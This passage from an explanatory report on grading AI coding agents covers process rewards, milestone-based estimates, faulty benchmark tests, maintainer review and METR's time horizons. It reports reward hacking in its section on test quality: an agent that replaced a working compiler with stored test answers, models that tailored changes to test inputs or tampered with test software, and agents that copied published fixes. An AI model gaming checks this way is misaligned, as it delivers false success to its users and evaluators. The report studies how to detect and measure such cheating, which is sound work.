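A single comparison of this kind is a very poor grade, though. Suppose the original action leads to success 60% of the time and the alternative 50% of the time. The credit then has the right sign in 30% of comparisons, the wrong sign in 20%, and is zero in the other half. Training can average out these errors over tens of thousands of comparisons, but one comparison isn't enough to tell whether a specific edit helped.

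### Models that predict the value

Developers train a process reward model to predict the value of a state or the quality of a step. Once trained, it can score a step without any continuations. Its training labels can come from continuations, from human judgements like those Lightman and colleagues collected for mathematics, or from simple rules.

In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) graded actions with rules. They collected an agent's attempts at SWE-bench tasks and rewarded actions for things like running successfully, opening relevant files, editing the right file and not repeating earlier actions. Each action also received a discounted share of the rewards that came after it. They trained a model on more than 15,000 of these labelled actions. When an agent later worked on a new task, the model scored several possible next actions and the agent took the highest-scoring one.

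On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an agent running on GPT-5 mini solved 57% without the reward model and 51% with it. With the reward model, the average attempt fell from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but its cost rose from about 3 cents to 5 cents. The six-point difference in tasks solved could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the reward model did harm and no evidence that it helped.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the rewards averaged 0.4894 on the tasks the agent solved and 0.4818 on the tasks it didn't. In this test, sensible habits such as opening the right files and avoiding repetition barely predicted whether the agent would succeed. The rules may be at fault rather than process reward models in general, since this model never learned to predict the chance of finishing.

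*SWE-TRACE* (2026) instead has a model score attempts against criteria written for each task, and combines the scores with the final test result. Two other teams built their own versions for comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues found that theirs raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 36.4% to 39.1%. Cui, Zhou and colleagues, who developed *SWE-MILE*, found that theirs raised it from 58.2% to 60.5% with a different base model, although they used an existing model as the judge instead of training one. Keeping the test result in the reward probably helps, because it limits the damage when the scores are wrong.

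Even a model that accurately predicts V, the chance of success from a given state, would be awkward for tracking progress over several years. It learns how likely the agents in its training data are to succeed, and a state that was nearly hopeless for a 2025 agent may be easy for a 2026 one. Retraining the model on newer agents would change what its scores mean.

### Rewards based on a potential

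Rewarding individual steps can also go wrong when the same progress is rewarded more than once. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

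The slides present a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is meant to be higher for states closer to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Over three steps, the total is

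(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in the middle cancel over any number of steps, so the total depends only on where the attempt starts and ends. Riding in a circle therefore earns nothing.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which behaviour is best, because the extra rewards lower the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The proof treats the end of the task as a single state with a fixed potential. With γ = 1, every finished attempt from the same start therefore earns the same total in extra rewards, whether it succeeds or fails. An agent can use these rewards to learn sooner that it is on the right track, but their total can't be used as a score.

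A designer could instead let the final potential depend on the quality of the finished code. The total would then be the final grade minus the starting grade, which is ordinary partial credit. That is why the stage-by-stage changes in the storage example added up to zero.

The credit V(s′) − V(s) is a potential-based reward, with V as the potential and γ = 1. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for training is the value of each state under the best possible behaviour, because learning would then be easy. But nobody knows that value before training is done, so designers have to use an estimate that is easier to compute.

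### How SWE-MILE scores a step

*SWE-MILE*, the training method that rewards changes in test results and the discovery of relevant files, uses two such estimates. For tasks that involve fixing a reported issue, it calculates them as follows.

The navigation potential measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found. A file scores 0 if the agent hasn't found it, 0.2 if its name has appeared in search results, and 1 if the agent has seen its contents. The potential is the average score over all the relevant files. A file's score never falls, so the agent gains nothing by opening it again. The list of relevant files comes from the data set's annotations or from the files changed in the human fix.

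The verification potential is

p − 0.1 × [1 if any regression test is broken, otherwise 0] − 0.5b,

where p is the share of failing-to-passing tests that now pass and b is the share of regression tests that now fail. The overall potential is 0.05 times the navigation potential plus 0.2 times the verification potential.

Suppose a task has three relevant files, four failing tests to fix and 200 regression tests. Opening one of the files for the first time earns up to 0.05/3, or about 0.017. An edit that fixes two of the four tests but breaks ten regression tests raises the verification potential to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.375, which earns 0.075. If the next edit repairs the ten broken tests, it earns another 0.025. The two edits together earn 0.1, the same as a single edit that fixed the two tests and broke nothing.

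To get the intermediate test results, a second copy of the environment repeats each change to the code and runs the tests while the agent keeps working. For bug fixes, this added only about two seconds to an average attempt. When the agent had to write a whole repository, the software ran the tests about 27 times per attempt at five minutes each, which adds up to more than two hours of testing for about half an hour of the agent's work.

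Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python tasks and then tested versions with parts of the reward removed.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average rounds per attempt on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| Final result only | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |
| Final result and navigation | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96 |
| Final result and verification | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87 |
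| All three | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |

The full method improved the score on SWE-bench Verified by 10.2 percentage points. Training on final results alone accounted for 5.8 of those points, and the step rewards added the other 4.4 and also made attempts shorter. Cui and colleagues report the best of several versions saved during training, which probably raises every trained model's score a little, so the differences between these models are more reliable than their scores.

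They found a similar benefit when they trained a larger model on whole repositories. Its score on NL2Repo-Bench, where agents build a repository from a written description, rose from 25.7 to 33.1. A standard method that uses only final results reached 28.0.

### Why a good training signal can be a bad measurement

Successful training with SWE-MILE's potential is only weak evidence that the potential measures progress. The theorem by Ng and colleagues holds for any potential, including one unrelated to progress. A bad potential may slow learning, but it does not change which behaviour is best.

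SWE-MILE also departs from the pure form in ways that would distort a score. Each step receives a share of the rewards earned by later steps, to give an agent credit for finding the code that it later fixes. The share is 18% for the step immediately before a reward and shrinks by a tenth with each step further back. A gain on the first step therefore counts once toward the total, while the same gain after a long search can count up to 2.8 times. This may make sense for training, but in a score it would give a slow agent more credit than a fast one for the same fix.

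Limits meant to keep training stable can bring back the bicycle problem. For whole repositories, a step can gain credit for at most three tests and lose credit for at most six. An agent could therefore break 99 tests in one edit, lose six points, and then earn 99 points by repairing them three at a time. Nothing suggests that the trained models did this, and their attempts became shorter.

Under the navigation score, an agent can also lose credit for not opening the file the developer changed, even if it correctly repairs the bug in a different file.

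Evaluators could use repeated continuation to check whether an easily computed score tracks real progress. They could take a few dozen states that the score rates equally, have the same agent continue repeatedly from each, and see whether it finishes about equally often. This would take a lot of compute, but they would need to do it only for a sample of states. If the agent finished much more often from one model's states than from another model's equally rated states, the score would not be suitable for comparing those models.

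### The milestone method for rare successes

When an agent almost never finishes a task, continuations from early states nearly always fail. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had this problem in 2024, when they wanted to estimate the chance that a model could complete dangerous tasks such as setting up its own infrastructure. They divided each task into milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and measured how often it reached the next. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is

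P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone after reaching the first. This resembles the q^n formula, except that each stage can have its own chance of success and the evaluator measures each one separately.

If a task has three milestones and the agent has a 10% chance of passing each, it completes the task 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who runs 300 complete attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead runs 100 attempts at each milestone, they should see about ten successes at each and could estimate the overall chance as 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. That estimate is still imprecise, but it is much more useful than knowing only that the agent failed.

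Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes complete, so that they could compare the estimates with real success rates. The tasks involved running commands, writing Python, and solving logic and mathematics problems, and each subtask depended on the one before. The researchers ran 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, starting later milestones from the agent's own successful attempts at the earlier ones.

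They first counted a complete attempt as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. Under this rule, the true success rate was within the method's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. They also proved that the method's estimates vary less than estimates from the same number of complete attempts.

But users normally care only about the final answer. When the researchers counted every attempt with a correct final answer as a success, the method consistently underestimated the success rate, and the true rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

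The estimates were too low because the formula covers only one route to success. If an agent completes a task through the expected milestones 10% of the time and by other routes another 15% of the time, its true success rate is 25%, but the method would estimate 10%. These tasks were chosen to be highly sequential, which should have suited the method. Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors on complex work such as debugging a large codebase, which may have several sensible starting points. The error could also grow as models improve. If newer models are better at finding other routes, the method will understate their progress.

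### How the starting state affects the estimate

The method also assumes that an agent's chance of reaching the next milestone doesn't depend on how it reached the last one. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), which makes the same assumption for training, notes that it is only approximate when resources carry over or when earlier delays leave the agent less time. In coding, the quality of the earlier work can matter too, because two programs may both pass the tests for a milestone even though one is much harder to extend.

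If evaluators start each milestone from clean, human-written code, they may overestimate how well the agent would do starting from its own code, which was the harder starting point in the study by Shastry and colleagues. Starting from the agent's own successful attempts avoids this problem, but only if the agent reaches each milestone often enough to supply varied starting states.

### Help from an expert

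When the agent couldn't pass a milestone even from a prepared state, Phuong and colleagues used another method, called expert best-of-N. The model proposes N actions, software sorts them by how likely the model was to produce them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

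This factor is ½ even when the expert picks the agent's first suggestion. For a task with ten steps, an agent whose first suggestion was always right would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although it might need no help. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on their tasks, it always underestimated the true success rates, and its estimates had little correlation with them. The expert's choices may still show where an agent gets stuck, but the estimate can't be used as a probability.

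### What does a failed attempt erase?

An agent may also get many tries at a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that its chance of eventually finishing depends heavily on what it loses when it fails. The paper reanalyses "Implement paper", a task with four milestones from the 2024 study. Two Gemini models had each failed all ten tries at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues had put the chance of one complete attempt succeeding below 1 in 2,700.

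The new analysis estimates how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 recorded failures give 97.5% confidence that the chance stays at or below 1% for 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, the same failures give that confidence for only ten attempts.

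The gap is so large because 40 failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, an agent that must start over after any failure has only about a 0.006% chance, each time it starts, of getting the four successes in a row that it needs. If the agent keeps its progress, it can fail any number of times between the four successes, as long as they come in the right order.

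Most coding agents are closer to the second case, since a failed test doesn't delete the code they have already written. Both guarantees also assume that the prepared starting states are no harder than the states an agent would reach by itself, and that the four milestones are the only route to the goal. The tests by Højmark and colleagues give good reason to doubt the last assumption, so the true limit could be lower than ten.

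## Does passing the tests mean that the work is good?

The grading methods described so far mostly assume that the final test results are correct. For example, an attempt continued from a saved state counts as a success if the tests pass at the end. But an agent can pass the tests with bad work, or fail them with good work because the tests are faulty.

### Tests of single features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking (scoring well without doing the real work) in long coding tasks by having agents write 30 programs from scratch. The programs range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

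For each program, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run while it works. Each visible test checks one feature. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine several features. For a database, visible tests separately check whether it can join two tables and whether it can group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires the features to work together, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

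Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed a large share of the held-out ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap between the share of visible tests passed and the share of held-out tests passed was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the software around the agent chose which version of the code to improve next.

The gap was larger for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

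The 27-point figure describes bad runs rather than typical ones, and length explains only about a fifth of the variation (an R² of 0.21). Because visible scores were close to 100%, the gap is roughly the share of held-out tests that the agent failed. Agents may fail more of them on long programs because long programs are harder to write. So the trend shows that a perfect visible score means less as programs get longer, but not that agents cheat more on long tasks.

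Some agents cheated. In one run, an agent told to write a C compiler first wrote a real one, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. It later wrote a program that compiled nothing and only stored the expected answers to the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The software managing the run selected it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

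Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked alone but not together. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a join. Zhao and colleagues include such cases in their measure of reward hacking, though this one looks more like ordinary bad design.

The visible tests resemble the milestones in a partial-credit score, since each covers a single piece of the program. An agent could reach almost every milestone and still deliver a program that fails in realistic use. A designer can guard against this by giving substantial weight to checks that test several pieces together.

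Showing agents these combined checks doesn't reliably improve their programs. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. (The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth nine points.)

A set of tests can also miss an entire kind of requirement. Zhao and colleagues ran their compiler tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had passed the standard suite of more than 900 C programs that its developers worked against. It also passed over 97% of the held-out tests that combine features in valid programs. But its score on all the held-out tests was 83%, because it accepted many invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite contained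 only valid programs, so it could not have revealed this fault.

### Shortcuts and how evaluators look for them

Jain describes more deliberate shortcuts on a set of over 100 tasks in which agents make real software run faster. Some models tailored their changes to the inputs used in the tests, and some interfered with the software that ran the tests. OpenAI's o3 attempted shortcuts in about 30% of the tasks. Jain says newer models still do this, but less often.

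Jain's team first tried to make the testing software harder to exploit. They then added a detector, because nobody could list every possible shortcut in advance. It gives GPT-5 the agent's change, an expert's change and the tests, and asks whether the agent cheated and why. The team repeats the question several times and takes the consensus. Repetition reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if GPT-5 makes the same mistake every time. Jain gives no error rate for the detector, so the 30% is best treated as rough.

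An agent may also find the published solution to its task. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from public projects, and a search can often find the fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents attempts in which agents did this. The centre blocked the routes it knew of but warned that more powerful models may find others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

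METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may involve reward hacking. Several people then examine each flagged run and decide whether to change its score.

Decisions about how to score cheating can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

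When an agent cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have completed the task honestly, so neither counting the run as a failure nor counting it as a success is obviously right as a measure of ability. For someone who wants working software, though, the run is a failure whether or not the agent could have done the task honestly.

### Each intermediate check is a new target

Process grading gives agents more graders to exploit. Suppose that 2% of checks have a weakness that an agent can find. With one check per task, 2% of tasks are affected. With 20 checks per task, the share of tasks with at least one weak check is

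1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

Each weak check is worth only a twentieth of the score, so using many checks need not raise the average score more than using a single one. But this assumes that every check is equally weak, which is probably too generous to process grading. A check on one part of an unfinished program can test less behaviour than a check on the whole program, so it is often easier to pass without doing the work. In the storage example, a milestone that only checked for customer records in the new database would give full credit to the careless patch that copies records the program never reads.

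Training makes this worse, because a model that earns reward by exploiting a weak check will learn to do it again. Even without training, an agent that can repeatedly try to raise a visible score may drift from the real goal. In earlier experiments, described in an appendix by Zhao and colleagues, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured the small program alone, and the hidden score measured a full workload that used it. After 10 rounds of edits, the share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. After 100 rounds, the difference was 57.8 points.

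The usual defence is to hide some tests from the agent. This works well against stored answers, as the fake compiler's score of zero shows. It works less well if the agent can submit repeatedly and learn each time whether it passed, as in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. Hidden tests also have to cover the right behaviour. The standard compiler suite would have missed the invalid programs even if it had been hidden from the developers.

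Reviewing suspicious runs catches some of what the tests miss, including changes to the testing software. But people can review only the runs that something has flagged, so they may never see a cheat that looks like ordinary code. Review also takes time. METR's roughly 1,000 runs should in theory finish in about a day, but a full evaluation, including restarts and review, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

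A third precaution is to keep the grades used for measurement out of training. A developer can reward a model for reaching milestones on one set of tasks and measure it on others, using checks that never affected the reward. This doesn't fully separate training from measurement, because a model may learn a general habit of looking for weak graders, and a developer who picks the version with the best benchmark score is still optimising slightly for the benchmark.

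Asking the agent to review its own work has given mixed results. In the appendix experiments, when agents reviewed their progress after every visible improvement, false improvements fell from 78.5% to 59.1% of cases on the graphics programs but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass valid tests and still be unusable, for example because it has no documentation or is too hard to maintain. In August 2025, METR tested this on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own fixes.

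The agent passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, and none could be merged into the project without further work.

Of the 15 changes, 11 had failed the tests, so only four are examples of bad work passing them. Four is too few for a firm estimate. Even if maintainers would merge half of all changes that pass, there would be about a 6% chance of all four failing review.

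All four of those changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't correctly implement the core function despite passing the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable, about a third of the average time for doing an issue from scratch. By that rough estimate, the agent had done a lot of useful work, although none of the four changes was ready to merge.

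The reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than much commercial or personal code. The agent was also simple, and METR thought better instructions might fix many of the faults.

### The larger comparison

In a follow-up, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They knew that the changes had passed automated tests, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

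To measure how often maintainers reject good human work, METR also gave the reviewers 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average under maintainer review than under the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

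The adjustment is sensible but imperfect. It assumes that maintainers' inconsistency affects human and AI work equally. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, and a few of the old fixes may not meet the projects' current standards. The gap was 35 points without the adjustment, so the finding that tests overstate how much work maintainers would accept doesn't depend on it.

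METR also had the maintainers rate how much progress each change made towards a version they could merge. The human fixes averaged about 90%, and 85% of them scored at least 80%. When METR counted any change rated above 80% as a pass, the models' adjusted scores were still about half of their test scores. Maintainers rejecting nearly finished work over small details therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

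Unlike real contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their code after a first review, so METR doesn't treat the rejections as proof of what the models cannot do. A fairer test of usefulness would measure the total time needed to get an acceptable change, including the reviewer's time.

The study gives good evidence that test scores overstated how much of the models' work was mergeable, but little evidence on whether they overstated the pace of progress. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than their test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

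These changes were also small, with the human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. The gap could well be larger for longer tasks, because they give an agent more design decisions to get wrong and the problems caused by poor design may appear only later. The only direct evidence on longer tasks in these two studies is the four changes from 2025, all from models that are now a year or more old.

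### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of contamination and partly because many tests rejected correct work. Engineers audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the task didn't mention. One set of tests for the code checker pylint imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. An agent that fixes the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests can check anything. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the task didn't describe. For example, one human-written change to SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three even though the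 task described only one.

The audit focused on tasks that were hard for models, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because the other 362 tasks may contain faults too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

METR's study found fewer cases of good work failing the tests than OpenAI's audit did. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a change for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%. The results are also hard to compare directly, because OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers checked whether it had rejected one that an agent wrote.

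If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to show improvement. But a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty task by supplying the detail that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned release notes that named a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of fixes or task descriptions from memory.

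Faulty tests and contamination therefore make each other worse. The tests fail a model with an original, correct solution and pass one that has seen the answer, so a rise in the score may reflect better recall of the benchmark.

OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while experienced engineers marked 34.1%. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers judged the main problem to be weak tests that could pass incomplete work.

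The best score on this benchmark was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that passed every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high, so some broken tasks can evidently be passed. Some of those passes may come from weak tests. Others may come from guessing an unstated requirement correctly, or from having seen the solution.

### How to read an error rate

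Datacurve, a company that makes coding data and benchmarks, separately audited SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts on individual attempts rather than its tasks. It reports "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", where a false positive is a wrong solution that passes and a false negative is a correct solution that fails.

These percentages could be shares of all the attempts reviewed, or the 25% could be a share of the correct solutions and the 8% a share of the incorrect ones. The table compares the two readings for 100 attempts, of which 60 are really correct.

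| Meaning of the percentages | Correct but rejected | Incorrect but accepted | Wrong verdicts | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of all attempts | 25 | 8 | 33 | 43% |
| Shares of correct and incorrect attempts | 15 | about 3 | about 18 | 48% |

VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the attempts it reviewed. That fits only the first meaning, because under the second the overall error rate would be a weighted average of 8% and 25% and could not exceed 25%.

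The first meaning is worse for the benchmark. In the example, the tests reject 25 of 60 correct solutions, or 42%. The exact share depends on how many of the reviewed attempts were correct, and would differ for another group of models.

Datacurve published these figures while launching DeepSWE, a rival benchmark, so it had a reason to look hard for faults. OpenAI's audit also found many tests that reject correct work, which makes the general finding more credible. The audit doesn't confirm Datacurve's exact rates, because a faulty task can still give the right verdict on most attempts.

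The effect on a benchmark score is easiest to see with error rates of the second kind. If the tests reject a quarter of correct solutions, a model that solves every task correctly will score 75%. If they also accept 8% of incorrect solutions, a model that truly solves a share a of the tasks will score

0.75a + 0.08(1 − a) = 0.08 + 0.67a.

A model that improves from 40% to 80% will appear to improve from 35% to 62%. The better model still scores higher, but the measured improvement is about a third smaller than the real one. As with errors by model judges, this holds only if the error rates are the same for every model. If a newer model is more likely to have seen the original fixes, the tests will reject fewer of its correct solutions, and part of its higher score will come from that.

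Running the model again may not help either. If the tests for a task require a function name that the description leaves out, they will probably reject the same correct solution every time. Averaging over many attempts would then give a very precise but wrong score.

### One human solution as the standard

Many of these faults arise because benchmarks judge every solution with tests written for a single human-written change. Gorinova and colleagues argue in their June 2026 position paper that such tests are fair only when the task leaves the agent no real choice about how to build the solution. Developers also ask agents to design interfaces, reorganise code and choose between architectures. Benchmarks built from past changes also tend to select problems with a clear description and a clean fix, so their tasks are tidier than much of developers' work.

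Gorinova and colleagues note that hidden tests check only local behaviour. A change can pass every test while duplicating existing code or ignoring the project's structure, which is close to what METR's maintainers found. They cite a study in which 7.8% of the SWE-bench changes that passed failed other tests written by the developers, and 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. By their own argument, though, the second figure can't be an error rate, because different behaviour may be just as good where the task leaves a choice.

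Their remedy is to test only behaviour that every correct solution must share. A test could check a general property, such as that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, or compare the program with several independent implementations instead of one. If a benchmark keeps a single human solution, its designers should say which of that solution's behaviours are required. ExpertCrowd-SWE checks its graders against alternative solutions, which serves the same purpose. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE also has hand-written checks of behaviour that do not require a specific implementation.

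The paper accepts the objection that a human solution is a reasonable standard, but only when the task is specified tightly enough. This concession matters because a tight specification also lets people build a large benchmark with little effort. Tests of general behaviour take more work to write, and an agent may still find a program that passes them but isn't useful.

The remedy also works better for correctness than for design. Gorinova and colleagues suggest grading whether a change reuses existing code, follows the project's conventions and keeps the links between its parts sound. Ordinary programs can check some of this, but much of it needs a person or a model judge, which has the limits described earlier. They say the central unsolved problem is how to specify what a system should do without prescribing how it does it, and they offer no experiment showing that design rules can be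 graded reliably. Human review is also an imperfect standard for checking such rules, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged.

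## How is AI progress over time measured, and where does the measurement fail?

Even a benchmark with perfect tests stops measuring progress once models pass nearly all of it. SWE-bench scores have risen from about 2% to about 81%, but that rise doesn't show how much harder the tasks models can complete have become, and the next benchmark starts again from a low score. Researchers have tried two main ways to build a scale that lasts longer. METR converts test results into the time humans need for the same tasks, and Epoch AI uses statistics to combine many benchmarks into one scale.

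### From test runs to a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays software engineers and other specialists, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. A task typically gets about four attempts, and its human time is the geometric mean of the successful ones. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours and two others give up, METR ignores the failures and the human time is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, compared with an ordinary average of five hours.

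METR then runs an agent on every task several times and reduces each run to a pass or a fail. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of passing, p, from the human time, t. Nguyen and Fithian write it as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

The left side, the logit of p, is the logarithm of the odds of success. An agent with a higher α does better at every task length, and β determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the logit is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

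Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6. Each doubling of the time a task takes a human lowers the logit by 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so its logit is 1.2 and the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or 77%.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

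On the same curve, the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. The logit of 80% is 1.39, and dividing it by the slope of 0.6 per doubling puts the horizon 2.31 doublings below 4 hours.

METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for four hours. The tasks also require little background knowledge, and METR compares them to work for a freelancer or a new hire. An agent with a four-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in four hours. Horizons also vary a lot between fields. Thomas Kwa reports in a January 2026 note for METR that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision.

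METR measures progress by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in the original data. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves for individual agents, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

### How the suite ran out

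The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily exploit the grader.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
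| Tasks of 8 hours or longer | 14 | 31 |
| Those with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new task suite made progress look faster, although the models had not changed. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says the differences in doubling time are within its margins of error.

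The added long tasks also made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

This improvement didn't last long. Three weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon, after a correction in March, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so more than half of that interval is beyond anything METR had tested. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6, that forecast looked too low, although Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

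When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. A November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

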